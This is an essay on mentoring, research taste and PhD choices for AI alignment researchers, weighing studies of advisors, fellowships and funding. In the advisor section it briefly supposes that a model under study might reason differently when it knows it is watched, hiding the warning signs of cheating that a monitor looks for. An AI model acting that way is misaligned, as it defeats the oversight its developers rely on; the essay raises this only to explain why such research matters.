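Small decisions in alignment research come fairly close to meeting these conditions. A mentor who has seen dozens of apparent discoveries disappear when someone reworded the prompt has had quick, clear feedback on a recurring pattern. Her feeling that a new result will disappear too deserves a lot of weight.

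Choosing problems well is much harder to learn from experience. Feedback is slow and covers only the projects people carry out, so a mentor who talks her mentees out of good ideas may never learn that they were good. The models people study also change quickly. Most importantly, nobody can yet observe whether research will make future AI systems safer, which is what most people in the field want from it. A mentor may learn to predict which projects will produce a well-received paper and mistake this for knowing which ones matter.

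Nanda has given an example from his own work. Sparse autoencoders break down a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. In 2025 he wrote that interpretability was at the tail end of a fad for incremental papers about them, some of which he had co-written, and that they hadn't changed the field in the way he had hoped. He still thinks the work made some sense at the time, but a mentee who had come to share his earlier enthusiasm would have picked up his mistake too.

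### Do experienced researchers agree?

If taste is a skill that experienced researchers share, they should agree more often than chance about which of two proposals is better. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (2026), collected data on this while building a test of AI models' research judgment. They asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety to score 135 research proposals, written by a language model, on a scale of 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

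Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two people in the other pair, who hadn't taken part in the discussion. Guessing would produce agreement about half the time.

| Preferences | Agreement | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 370 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 353 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 76 |
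| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 65 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% | under 20 |

Overall, the researchers hardly agreed, and talking to a colleague didn't help. They agreed clearly more often than chance only when they had discussed the proposals and felt strongly about them. Even that result is uncertain. If the 65 comparisons were independent, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere between about 57% and 79%, but they aren't fully independent because the same few people made them. The result was also the best of several combinations of confidence and discussion, so it may be partly due to luck.

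The test was harder than most conversations with a mentor. The proposals in each comparison answered the same question and had already passed several rounds of filtering, so many may have been about equally good. The researchers sometimes judged work outside their own specialties, and some had little more experience than a MATS fellow. A senior mentor comparing two ideas in her own area would probably do better. The study also measured only what the researchers preferred, so it can't show who was right.

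Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work. A mentee can reduce both by writing more clearly and checking the literature. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from different views about how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. When a mentor's advice rests on one of these, another experienced researcher might well give the opposite advice, and the mentee should find out whether the disagreement is about facts, which she can test, or about priorities.

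### How mentees copy mistakes

The number of opinions a mentor provides doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that each score a mentor gives to an idea is made up of three parts:

score = true value + the mentor's bias toward that kind of idea + random error

If the random error is typically 1.5 points, averaging the scores of 25 similar ideas reduces it to about 0.3, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of scores. Averaging doesn't reduce bias, so a mentor who overrates interpretability projects by two points will still do so on average, however many Ines brings him. As she gets better at predicting his scores, she learns his bias as accurately as his good judgment, so she can't tell from her success whether her own taste is improving.

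In a reply that Olah includes in his essay, Christian Szegedy says that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began with ideas that everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns about survivorship bias, because people who ignored good advice and got nowhere are rarely asked for research tips. He also suspects that many doctoral students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start, although others would thrive.

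A mentee can test her mentor's judgment by comparing his predictions with what happened, as Ines did. Olah suggests two more checks that don't depend on the mentor. When other people publish work on an idea she once had, she can compare their results with what she expected. She can also find a neighboring school of researchers with different taste and write out the strongest version of their view. Neither check provides much feedback, but a few independent results can reveal a bias that a hundred more scores from the same mentor would not.

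### Does mentees' taste improve?

The most direct evidence from alignment comes from MATS, which asked fellows in its Winter 2023-24 cohort to rate their own research taste from 1 to 10 at the beginning and end of the program. MATS described a fellow at 5 as able to tell when she was stuck but not necessarily able to find a direction that would work. A fellow at 8 could usually identify and pursue fruitful directions independently, and a fellow at 10 could lead a research team.

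The average rating rose by 1.35 points, a little less than half the distance from 5 to 8. Fellows' knowledge of the field's main research agendas rose more (1.93 points), as did their technical skills (1.53). Taste could plausibly improve more slowly than knowledge, but a point on one scale may not mean the same as a point on another.

The 1.35 points are also hard to interpret. Fellows who enjoyed the program, like the mentors who took training courses, have a motive to rate themselves generously, but those who discovered how difficult research is may rate themselves lower. Some fellows' ratings fell over the program, and MATS suggests that they may have overrated themselves at the start or used the scale differently on a different day. Mentors rated the same fellows' taste at 7.2 on average, but only once, halfway through, so their ratings can't show any change.

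Even if the gain was real, mentoring may not have caused it. The fellows did research nearly full-time for ten weeks, surrounded by other researchers, and would presumably have learned something without a mentor. About a quarter of them said that if MATS hadn't existed, they would most likely have spent the winter doing alignment research on their own. People who actually did that would make a good comparison group, but MATS didn't survey any.

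A better test wouldn't be very expensive. A program could collect descriptions of experiments that its mentors have finished but not published, and ask mentees to predict the results at the start and again, with different experiments, at the end. Applicants who narrowly missed a place could do the same. The test would leave out much of research judgment, since predicting a result is easier than choosing a problem, but it wouldn't rely on self-ratings. Mentors could take it too, using one another's experiments.

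## Does good mentorship change researchers' careers?

Researchers with successful mentors tend to do well themselves. This doesn't show that the mentors helped, because a well-known mentor gets many applications and can choose people who might have done well under anybody. Statisticians call a difference that arises this way a selection effect.

Alignment is too young to have records of whole careers, so most of the useful evidence comes from older sciences, where researchers can link a dissertation from 1970 to its author's later papers, jobs, students and prizes.

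### How selection can look like mentoring

Suppose 200 students begin doctorates, half of them strong and half weaker, and famous advisors get first pick. Of the strong students, 40% will become professors, compared with 10% of the weaker ones, regardless of who advises them.

| Advisors | Strong students | Weaker students | Become professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 80 | 20 | 34% |
| Ordinary | 20 | 80 | 16% |

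The famous advisors' students are more than twice as likely to become professors, although mentoring has no effect at all in this example.

Someone who knew which students were strong could compare only those students, and would find that 40% became professors whether or not their advisor was famous. But she usually has only a rough sign of ability, such as an exam grade. Suppose 75% of the strong students and 25% of the weaker ones got high grades, and advisors chose students by interview, without seeing the grades. Among students with high grades, 38% of the famous advisors' students would become professors, compared with 23% of the others. Comparing students with similar grades reduces the gap from 18 percentage points to 15, and selection still explains all of the remaining gap.

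At three Dutch universities, economics students were more likely to finish their doctorates if their supervisors had strong research records. This seems to be because those supervisors attracted and selected better students, as van Ours and Ridder concluded in *Fast Track or Failure*. They found no evidence that having an active researcher as a supervisor made a difference.

*Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2025), a much larger study, linked about 8,000 economics graduates of eight elite American universities to their advisors. Students of prolific, research-active advisors published more. To reduce the selection problem, Angrist and Diederichs then compared whole schools at different times. Employing more prolific advisors should raise a school's average if they make their students better, but if they only attract the best students within the school, it will change who advises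 whom and leave the average the same.

At the school level, the evidence that advisors made a difference was much weaker, though it held up best for advisors' own research output. Eight schools provide few averages to compare, so this doesn't prove that advisors have no effect. But selection could also exaggerate the remaining association, because a school with more stars may attract better applicants.

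### What large comparisons of advisors found

How fast a field can grow depends partly on how many mentees become mentors, and mathematics has unusually good records of this. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) counts the students trained by each of 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. It compares the real family tree of advisors and students with 1,000 artificial ones, made by randomly swapping advisors among people who graduated in the same year.

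For advisors who trained at least ten students, those taken on in the first third of the advisor's career later trained 29% more students of their own than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer. Surprisingly, the students of advisors who trained fewer than three people also trained more than expected, by 37%.

Malmgren and colleagues suggest two explanations, but their data can't distinguish between them. As their careers went on, prolific advisors may have given each student less attention. Or students who wanted to become professors may have looked for rising stars, while less ambitious students went to established advisors.

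Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried more seriously to deal with selection. They used data on 37,157 mentors and mentees in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They grouped mentors who had been similar on 11 attributes, including citations, number of students and university rank, up to the year one of them won a major prize. Students who graduated before the prize couldn't have chosen that mentor because of it. If students judge mentors by their records, the mentors in each group should also have attracted students of similar ability.

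The future prizewinners' students did much better in the raw data. The gap was smaller once Ma and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the students and between their mentors:

| Mentee's outcome | Raw ratio | Adjusted ratio | 95% interval for adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Elected to the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
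| Both of these, and in the top 25% for citations | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.3 |

The intervals follow from the standard errors in the paper. For the second and third outcomes, they barely exclude no difference. The adjusted ratios are odds ratios, but because the outcomes are rare, they are close to ratios of probabilities.

Some evidence suggests that the two groups of students were similar. They got first jobs at universities of almost identical rank, and a sample of them had similar IQ scores. But a perceptive student may notice which of two equally cited professors has the better ideas years before a prize committee does. If so, the students who chose future prizewinners had better judgment from the start, which their first jobs and IQ scores wouldn't necessarily show.

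Prizes and academy elections also depend on who puts a person forward. Existing members of the National Academy elect new ones, and in Ma and colleagues' model, having a member as a mentor was associated with roughly double the odds of election, a stronger association than having a future prizewinner as a mentor. A mentor's support can change a career without teaching the mentee to do better research.

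The adjusted ratios may also be too low. Ma and colleagues adjusted for the mentees' own citations and co-authors, which good mentoring might have improved. Adjusting for something that mentoring changes can hide part of its effect.

### Younger advisors and bigger groups

Mentees can often choose between a young advisor and an established one, even though most can't choose a future prizewinner. Hong, Liu and Ni (2026), in *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, compared the two using 250,838 advisor-student pairs from 312 American universities. They counted an advisor as early-career if the advisor was less than ten years past their own doctorate for most of the student's training, and as late-career after 20 years. They matched the groups on characteristics such as the student's earlier publications and the rank of the university.

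During the doctorate, students of early-career advisors published slightly more than students of late-career advisors. The difference was 6% of the average output in their field and year, or 0.3 papers if the average was five. The difference in citations per paper was larger, at about 25% of the field average.

Hong and colleagues also report that early-career advisors' students had 27.5% higher odds of becoming professors in the United States than late-career advisors' students. If 10% of the late-career advisors' students got such jobs, about 12.4% of the early-career advisors' students would. That difference matters to a student who badly wants to be a professor, but it comes far from guaranteeing the job.

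Established advisors had a different advantage. In four of the five fields, their students were more likely than early-career advisors' students to later work with one of their advisor's collaborators without the advisor, with odds roughly 14% to 24% higher. In medicine and health, the reverse was true.

Students of late-career advisors also scored higher on disruption, which measures whether later papers cite a paper instead of the work it built on. But the difference was only 0.006 during training, and it was no longer significant after Hong and colleagues accounted for how disruptive the advisors' own papers were.

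The evidence on jobs at top universities is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Hong and colleagues divided the top 30% of universities into three tiers and compared two groups of more experienced advisors with early-career advisors in five fields, for 30 comparisons in total. After accounting for students' publications, they describe three significant advantages for more experienced advisors, none in the top tenth of universities. One or two of the 30 comparisons could easily have been significant by chance.

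Advisors also differ in how many people they supervise at once. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, analyzed records of 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They measured the size of a mentee's group by counting everyone her mentor had trained within five years of her graduation, and compared the largest 25% of groups with the smallest 25%. They counted a mentee as having survived in academia if she trained at least one mentee of her own within 25 years.

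In the 1990s, the survival rate was 30% to 40% lower for mentees from big groups than for those from small groups. But survivors from big groups had more mentees and more citations per year than survivors from small groups. Big groups may have taught them more or given them better contacts. The same pattern would also appear if big groups lost more of their weaker members, which would raise the average of those who remained. When Xing and colleagues also counted mentees who hadn't survived, mentees from small groups had more citations on average.

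"Survival" is also defined narrowly here. The records come from a website that volunteers fill in, so a scientist whose students nobody entered counts as a dropout. Someone who left academia to lead a research team at a company also counts as a dropout, though many alignment researchers would consider that a very good outcome.

### When co-authors count as mentors

All of these studies rely on records of who mentored whom, such as dissertations, but much mentoring never appears in them. A doctoral student may learn more from a postdoc than from her advisor, and researchers have looked for a way to include such informal mentors.

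AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan (2019) inferred mentorship from co-authorship in *The Impact of Informal Mentorship in Academic Collaborations*. They called scientists junior for the first seven years after their first publication and senior after that. When a junior and a senior scientist from the same discipline, both US-based, published together, they counted the senior one as a mentor. This gave them 2.5 million pairs.

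"The association between early career informal mentorship in academic collaborations and junior author performance", a 2020 paper that was later retracted, reported that junior scientists whose senior co-authors had more citations later wrote papers cited up to 36% more. It also reported that papers by people with more female mentors later received up to 35% fewer citations. It suggested that women who stay in academia might benefit from male mentors, and that policies encouraging women to mentor women could hold back those women's careers.

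*Nature Communications* published a version of the paper in November 2020. It drew strong criticism, much of it about treating co-authors as mentors, and the authors retracted it the next month.

The measure can misidentify mentors. It counts a statistician eight years into her career as a mentor if she spends an afternoon checking the numbers for somebody's paper, but misses a professor who meets a student every week for two years and keeps his name off her papers. Ke, Liang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A dataset of mentorship in science with semantic and demographic estimations* that mentoring can start long before anyone publishes and may never lead to a publication.

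Because of this, the result about gender could have appeared even if women and men were equally good mentors. AlShebli and colleagues matched junior scientists by discipline, but used only nine broad ones, such as biology and medicine. Suppose one branch of medicine has more women and its papers get fewer citations. A junior researcher there will have more female co-authors and fewer citations, however good her mentors are. A sample of 2.5 million pairs makes chance errors tiny, but it doesn't correct for this kind of bias.

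The same mistake would be easy to make in alignment. Papers from cohort programs may list a mentor, a co-mentor who came to some of the meetings, and someone who provided computing power. A study that counted all of them as mentors would greatly overstate the amount of mentoring.

Setiono, Ho and Lambert (2026), in *How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success*, asked recipients of career development awards from the US National Institutes of Health about their mentors. The recipients relied on several mentors besides their main advisor. Research mentors were associated with outcomes such as publications and grants, while career and personal support more often came from other people, such as coaches and sponsors. The outcomes are self-reported, but the findings fit the idea that supervision is several jobs that different people can do. A study of only the official advisor would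 miss some of this help.

### Evidence closer to an experiment

The best way to solve the selection problem is to find a case where something other than talent determined who got good mentoring. Between 1933 and 1934, the Nazi government dismissed 18% of Germany's mathematics professors, most of them because they were Jewish or had Jewish ancestry. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 and the University of Berlin lost 5 of its 13, while many other departments lost none.

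Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used these dismissals to study the 690 people who received doctorates in mathematics from German universities between 1923 and 1938. He compared how students' outcomes changed in departments that lost professors with how they changed in departments that didn't, so long-standing differences in how well departments' students did couldn't distort the result. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' earlier work, and estimated how a difference of one standard deviation in quality affected its students.

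| Student's outcome | Average | Effect of one standard deviation in faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | 16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | 6.3 |

These effects are large, each at least half the average. Some of the harm could have come from the upheaval itself, since a student whose advisor has fled the country will struggle even if an equally good replacement arrives. But the dismissals raised average quality in some departments, including Aachen's, because the dismissed professors had fewer citations than those who stayed. This makes it easier to separate the effect of quality from the effect of upheaval. Waldinger also accounted for the number of students per professor.

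The quality of the whole department changed, not just that of the advisor. When Göttingen's students lost their professors, they lost lecturers, examiners, people to ask about a proof, and people who could write to a colleague about a job, so the results can't show how much of the damage came from losing an individual mentor.

In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger used the same dismissals to study the scientists who remained. The quality of the local faculty didn't affect how much professors published, but the quality of their co-authors did. His explanation is that young researchers depend much more on the people around them because they don't yet have a professional network outside their own university. If that's right, a newcomer to alignment loses more by working alone on a grant than a senior researcher would.

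Ma and colleagues write that randomly assigning students to mentors is impossible in practice because it may harm students' careers. But the American Economic Association has run a similar experiment with junior professors. Its CeMENT workshops offer mentoring to female economists preparing for tenure review, and the organizers chose at random which applicants could attend. Those selected and those turned away had therefore all wanted mentoring enough to apply.

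*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) reported on the first group, from 2004, after five years. On average, the women who attended had three more publications and 0.4 more major federal grants than those who didn't. They were also 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a top journal. After three years, the effects for the 2004 and 2006 groups combined were smaller but still significant. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) found that women who had attended were more likely to stay in academia and to have tenure at one of the world's top 30 or 50 institutions for economics.

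Three extra publications seems like a lot to expect from a workshop, and the five-year figures come from a single year's applicants, so the true effect may be smaller. Still, this trial is the best evidence that mentoring can change a research career. Unlike the trials of mentor training, it compared people who received mentoring with people who didn't, and it measured their career outcomes rather than their opinions of the mentoring. The workshop also introduced junior economists to each other, and the trial can't separate the effect of those contacts from that of the mentors' advice.

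An alignment program could run a similar trial with the applicants it finds hardest to choose between. MATS could use the people on its waitlist and those who only just got in. Suppose it admitted 30 of 60 such applicants by lottery, and two years later 70% of those admitted worked in the field, compared with 50% of those turned away. The margin of error on this 20-point difference would be about 24 points, so one cohort wouldn't be enough to show that the program had an effect. Four cohorts would reduce the margin to about 12 points, and MATS could enroll them in well under two years at three cohorts a year.

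Many of the people who lost the lottery would find a place in another program. The trial would then show how much better MATS is than the next best option, which is probably what a donor wants to know. It wouldn't show whether the mentors, the stipend or the other fellows caused the difference. To learn about mentors, the program could toss a coin whenever two mentors wanted the same applicant and she had no preference between them.

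### What carries over to alignment

Waldinger found a large effect of faculty quality, while Angrist and Diederichs found little clear evidence that prolific advisors improve their students. Both results can hold because the studies made different comparisons. Some of the students Waldinger studied were in departments that lost more than half of their professors, whereas Angrist and Diederichs compared advisors within a group of excellent schools. Having capable researchers around may matter a great deal, and much more than having the most distinguished one.

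This suggests that a newcomer such as Ines, who has no guidance, should care more about finding a competent mentor with enough time than a famous one. It also suggests that a program gains more by reaching people who would otherwise work alone than by moving people from good mentors to slightly better ones. Neither conclusion is certain, since one study is about German mathematicians in the 1930s and the other is about economists.

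The results on career stage are mildly encouraging for a young field in which many mentors have only a few years of experience. But the early-career advisors Hong and colleagues studied had all completed doctorates and become professors, usually after a lot of competition. Someone who starts mentoring after one good project is much less experienced.

Many alignment mentees also have more than one mentor. In *A genealogical approach to academic success*, Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020) studied over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. They found that people with several doctoral supervisors went on to supervise more students than people with one. When the supervisors had very different expertise, mentees were more likely to train many students but also more likely to train none. A promising student may find it easier to get a second supervisor,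 so selection could again explain some of this.

Length is a bigger obstacle. The doctoral students in these studies usually spent several years with their advisors, while a MATS fellow might get only a dozen hours of meetings with her mentor. Among these cases, brief mentoring seems to have made a difference only in CeMENT, but the women who attended already knew how to do research and were learning how to get through the next stage of an academic career. A short alignment program may therefore be better at providing introductions and practical advice than at developing research judgment.

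Selection is probably at least as strong in alignment as in the doctoral programs. MATS accepts so few applicants that many of those it chooses might have entered the field anyway. The high share of its alumni who work in the field should be compared with the share of equally promising people who would have done so without MATS, which nobody knows.

Citations and professorships are also poor measures of success in AI alignment, where some of the best-known researchers work at companies and post their results on forums. Counting jobs in the field would avoid treating these researchers as dropouts, but it would give the same credit to people whose work makes AI safer and people whose work doesn't.

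A follow-up after two or three years may be too early to tell which mentors were best. In Ma and colleagues' study, students of future prizewinners averaged 28 citations a year for roughly the first ten years after graduation, compared with 37 for other students, and moved ahead only after that. MATS's first participants finished in 2022, so they won't reach the ten-year mark until 2032.

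## When does a PhD give an alignment researcher good supervision?

A student who meets her advisor for an hour a week, 45 weeks a year, spends about 225 hours with him over five years. A fellow in a 12-week program gets 12 hours at the same rate. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan write in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that most people need at least an hour every other week. At that rate, a student would still get over 100 hours in five years.

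A fellow may be no worse off than a doctoral student in any given week, but if her project takes four months, she leaves before she finds out whether she chose a good problem. A doctoral student can choose badly, find out and choose again, perhaps ten times, with the same advisor watching. A doctorate therefore seems a good place to learn to choose problems, but that depends on the advisor and on whether anyone nearby can tell the student if her research matters for alignment.

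### How doctoral advising works

A PhD student's freedom depends partly on who pays her fees and living costs. If the money comes from a grant that her advisor won for a particular project, she will probably work on that project. Some students support themselves by teaching, which takes time from research. In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024), Bilal Chughtai encourages junior safety researchers to apply but warns them not to start without funding.

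An advisor can also steer the topic without funding the work, since few students will spend a year on an idea he dislikes. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, by someone who quit a German doctorate in AI safety, makes this point in response to the common belief that doctoral students can study whatever they like. The advisor also has a large say in when a student graduates. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours in a 2025 interview that he had heard of supervisors who delay graduation for as long as possible to get more work out of their students. Most advisors have a better incentive, because colleagues judge them partly by how well their students do.

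In a well-run group, a new student starts as something like an apprentice to an older student or a postdoc (a researcher with a recent doctorate). The older colleague helps with code and experiments, and the advisor comments on the direction, often weekly. Gleave suggests spending the first year or two learning to carry out projects, even if they are other people's or unrelated to safety. Meanwhile, the student keeps a list of her own ideas and turns the best into one- or two-page proposals. After this period, she should work more and more on her own ideas.

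In *PhD*, a retrospective on his doctorate, Vinitsky writes that advisors generally aren't there for low-level questions and that lab-mates often have much the same skills as the person who is stuck. He found it easier to get help as an intern at large companies. A group with two patient postdocs and an overbooked professor may therefore supervise a beginner better than a famous professor with six first-year students.

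### An advisor who works on safety

Suppose Ines takes her cheating project to an advisor who works on alignment. He can tell her that her measurements are too noisy, and also that a model might reason differently if it knew somebody was reading, so her warning sign might disappear just when people needed it. She gets technical feedback and alignment judgment from the same person.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is one place to look. Its *Our People* lists affiliated professors such as Emma Pierson, who planned to take doctoral students in autumn 2025. Dylan Hadfield-Menell runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT. One of his doctoral students, Stephen Casper, also leads a MATS stream, according to the biographies in *Speakers and panelists*, so a newer student there could learn from a colleague who already supervises fellows. 80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI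 Alignment / Safety* lists supervisors at other universities, including David Bau at Northeastern and Martin Wattenberg at Harvard.

An applicant should check what a group means by "safety". *Our People*, from Stanford's AI safety center, lists one student working on AI alignment, another on formal verification of nonlinear systems, and a postdoc who teaches robots to work safely with humans. An expert in robot safety may never have thought about models that deceive their users. A few of the group's recent papers will usually show which kind of safety it studies.

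Even the right advisor may pass on his blind spots to Ines along with his judgment. Gleave recommends a reading group in which one student studies an outside researcher's agenda and defends it while everyone else argues against it. This is easier on people's feelings than attacking the agenda of someone in the room.

### A sympathetic advisor in a related area

Now suppose her advisor studies software testing. He likes her question and quickly notices that her method flags a lot of honest code as cheating. But he doesn't know whether a warning sign in today's models would help with a model that had learned to hide its intentions, so she needs someone else for that. She could follow Gleave's advice to ask safety researchers whether a proposal would help if it worked, and to ask other AI researchers whether it is feasible and technically interesting.

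A second supervisor is the most lasting solution, since the arrangement can continue for the whole doctorate. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, nine of the 14 fellows describe themselves as doctoral students, and four of those nine name two advisors. The foundation funds research on how AI systems cooperate or collude, which crosses several disciplines, so joint supervision may be more common among its fellows than elsewhere. One of the four, Aashiq Muhamed of Carnegie Mellon, has also been a MATS scholar twice. Programs like MATS give students a few months with a specialist and contacts they can keep afterward.

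An outside collaborator is easier to find but more likely to drop out. A researcher at a nonprofit may join a call every fortnight until her own deadlines get in the way. The collaborator and the advisor can also disagree. If the advisor wants to submit to a conference in May and the collaborator wants another month to test newer models, the advisor will usually win, because the student needs his approval for her thesis. It helps to discuss this before the project starts.

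### An advisor with no interest in safety

Ines could still learn a lot about research from an advisor who didn't care about alignment. Replying to a critic in the comments on his post, Gleave wrote that safety researchers who had neither a doctorate nor close mentoring often don't compare results with a baseline, repeat runs with different random seeds or report confidence intervals.

But nobody in the group would tell her that a well-run experiment didn't matter for safety. Another commenter, with a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, doubted that students even get much practice at judging research in general. He guessed that they usually spend less than 1% of their working time developing and evaluating research programs.

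One way out is to change groups. Rohin Shah, now Nanda's manager at Google DeepMind, began his doctorate in program synthesis, which aims to get computers to write programs. He moved to the Berkeley center at the start of his fourth year, according to the biography in Machine Ethics' *Pages tagged*, and was still a student there in his sixth. A student who already knows she wants to work on alignment would do better to ask in her first year about moving.

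Another option is to keep the advisor and look for alignment guidance in the summer. ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists Adam Dionne, an applied physics student at Harvard who models the collective behavior of ants, cells and centipedes, with a project on safety frameworks for AI companies. A summer like this can help a student decide whether to change fields, but it doesn't give her alignment guidance for the rest of the year, and her advisor has to agree to let her go. Without a realistic plan to move or bring in a second supervisor, this kind of doctorate is hard to recommend to someone already set on alignment. Gleave thinks an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit probably beats a low-ranked program with nobody working on safety.

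### Funding that comes with more freedom

Outside funding makes the last two cases easier, because an advisor has less reason to object to a project he isn't paying for. One of the most generous sources is the Vitalik Buterin fellowship, which covers five years of fees, a stipend of $40,000 a year and a $10,000 fund for research expenses (Future of Life Institute, *Technical PhD Fellowships*). The institute has paused the program, won't accept applications in autumn 2026, and has given no date for reopening it.

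The fellowship also came with the condition that fellows who take a job at a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI within two years of finishing must give half of their gross pay to charity, even if they join a safety team. The institute believes such a move does more harm than good. An applicant who hoped to work at one of these companies would have had to weigh five years of freedom against this condition.

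The Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowship is still open, and the deadline for the next round is 20 December 2026 (*2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*). For 2026, the foundation chose 14 fellows from 240 applications, about 6%, which is almost the same rate as MATS. All fellows receive budgets for computing and conferences, but only a few top-ranked ones get help with living expenses, up to $40,000 a year for at most three years. The support also depends on the student continuing to work on cooperative AI, so it wouldn't suit Ines unless she changed her question.

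Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is broader. It covers graduate study for people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks, and accepts applications all year from any country. A student who already has funding can apply if that funding restricts her research topic or requires her to teach.

### Should more newcomers do a PhD?

Gleave thinks a doctorate should be the default for people who want to become research leads, who come up with research ideas, choose between them and decide what to do about the results. He doesn't think most people in AI safety need one. He argues largely from the shortcomings of the alternatives. An independent researcher may spend six months testing an idea that an experienced mentor would have doubted within a week. An engineer at a company usually carries out ideas that someone else chose, and many safety nonprofits have a fixed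 agenda and fairly junior staff.

One commenter replied that mentors aren't so scarce, since MATS keeps adding good ones and many researchers would gladly give a newcomer 30 minutes a week. Another pointed out that this mentorship lasts only a few months, while research taste probably takes years to develop. The first commenter suggested that many mentors would happily continue after the program. Nanda does continue with some of his. He told 80,000 Hours that he had about 16 fellows, twice his usual intake, because he isn't very good at getting people to move on.

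More people offer to mentor for MATS than it needs, which supports the commenter, but only for short commitments. A fellowship can give Ines her first mentor within months, whereas someone who applies for a doctorate in December usually starts the next September. In the following years the doctorate has the advantage, because her advisor has a duty to her, while her former fellowship mentor can stop replying at any time. She could do a fellowship first and then a doctorate. Chughtai particularly recommends a PhD application for people who have just finished a program like MATS and don't have firm plans. Applying takes between a few days and a few weeks of work, and a successful applicant still has months to decide.

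Nanda has only an undergraduate degree but leads a team at Google DeepMind, and he joked that the most important thing in his career was not wasting five years on a doctorate. He attributes most of his success to the luck of joining a tiny field just before it grew. People entering interpretability in 2026 can't join it that early, so his career is weak evidence about what they should do.

His advice is more moderate than the joke. He sees a PhD as a place to gain skills, and thinks students should leave if they get a research job where they expect to do better. He persuaded Josh Engels to leave an interpretability PhD a few years early and join his team, though he admits he is biased about whether that was right. He doesn't mention the drawback that students who leave early can't train the juniors in their group, and few will become professors. Zhijing Jin, a Buterin fellow from 2022, is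 now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, where she can supervise her own students.

Nanda does agree with defenders of the doctorate on one major point: the field needs people who can start new research agendas, and universities often leave students alone long enough to develop one, while company managers are less likely to give researchers that freedom. Writing on his website TurnTrout in 2024, Alex Turner very fondly remembered steering his own research as a doctoral student. But freedom didn't automatically make him independent. The first mistake he describes in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* is letting social dynamics distract him, including by trying to catch up with other thinkers.

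### Publications, computing power and time

Students need papers to get jobs, and advisors need papers to get grants. This teaches students to write for machine learning researchers outside the alignment community, but it can also distort what they work on. Ines's finding that the probability of cheating usually rises gradually would help anyone building a monitor, but reviewers might prefer a new detection method that beats the previous one by two points, even if no company would ever use it. The former student in Germany found that academics often asked first whether an idea would make a popular paper.

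Limited computing power hinders interpretability and benchmark research less than work that requires training frontier models. A reply below the same post calls computing power a "medium-sized deal", saying academics can often show that an idea works on a 7-billion-parameter model but then need somebody with more resources to try it at a larger scale. Ines could run all of her experiments on a small open model, but only people with access to the newest models could check whether the result holds for those models. According to *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)*, the fellowship tried to narrow this gap by offering early access to the latest models where available.

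The length of a doctorate is a bigger problem for people who expect rapid AI progress. Gleave reasons that someone who expects transformative AI in ten years could train for five and contribute for five. A commenter objected that AI expected *within* ten years might arrive after one. Another answered that a doctorate could still be worthwhile if it tripled the quality of someone's research, even if it left them only half as much time to do that research.

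A rough calculation shows how much depends on these expectations. Suppose Ines thinks there is a 50% chance that her research will come too late if it takes more than a certain number of years, and that the chance is the same each year. The table shows how many times more productive a five-year doctorate would have to make her, compared with taking another research job now.

| 50% chance of being too late within | If her doctoral research is useless for safety | If it is half as useful as the other job |
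|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 years | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 years | 5.7 times | 3.3 times |

In the five-year case, half of her expected useful time falls after the doctorate, so she has to be twice as productive then to make up for five wasted years. The last column shows that an advisor who helps her do useful safety research from the start lowers the improvement she needs, which is why the choice of advisor matters so much. Being willing to leave for a better job lowers it too. But with a 50% chance of being too late within two years, a doctorate looks like a poor choice in both columns.

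Rapid progress in AI can also make a long research agenda obsolete. Turner wrote that from 2018 to 2021 he had expected a longer path to advanced AI, through robots and systems that learn by trial and error. Progress came through language models instead, and by 2024 the uses he had suggested for his doctoral work seemed quaint to him.

### Questions to ask before accepting

An applicant can ask a prospective advisor:

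- Who would pay for the position, and does the money come with a particular project?
- How often do first-year students meet you, and who helps them between meetings?
- What happened the last time a student wanted to pursue an idea you disliked?
- What result on this question would change how people build or test AI systems?
- Can students have a second supervisor, or spend a summer at a safety program or company?
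- How long did your last few students take to graduate, and what held up the slowest?
- Do you expect to stay at the university for the next five years?

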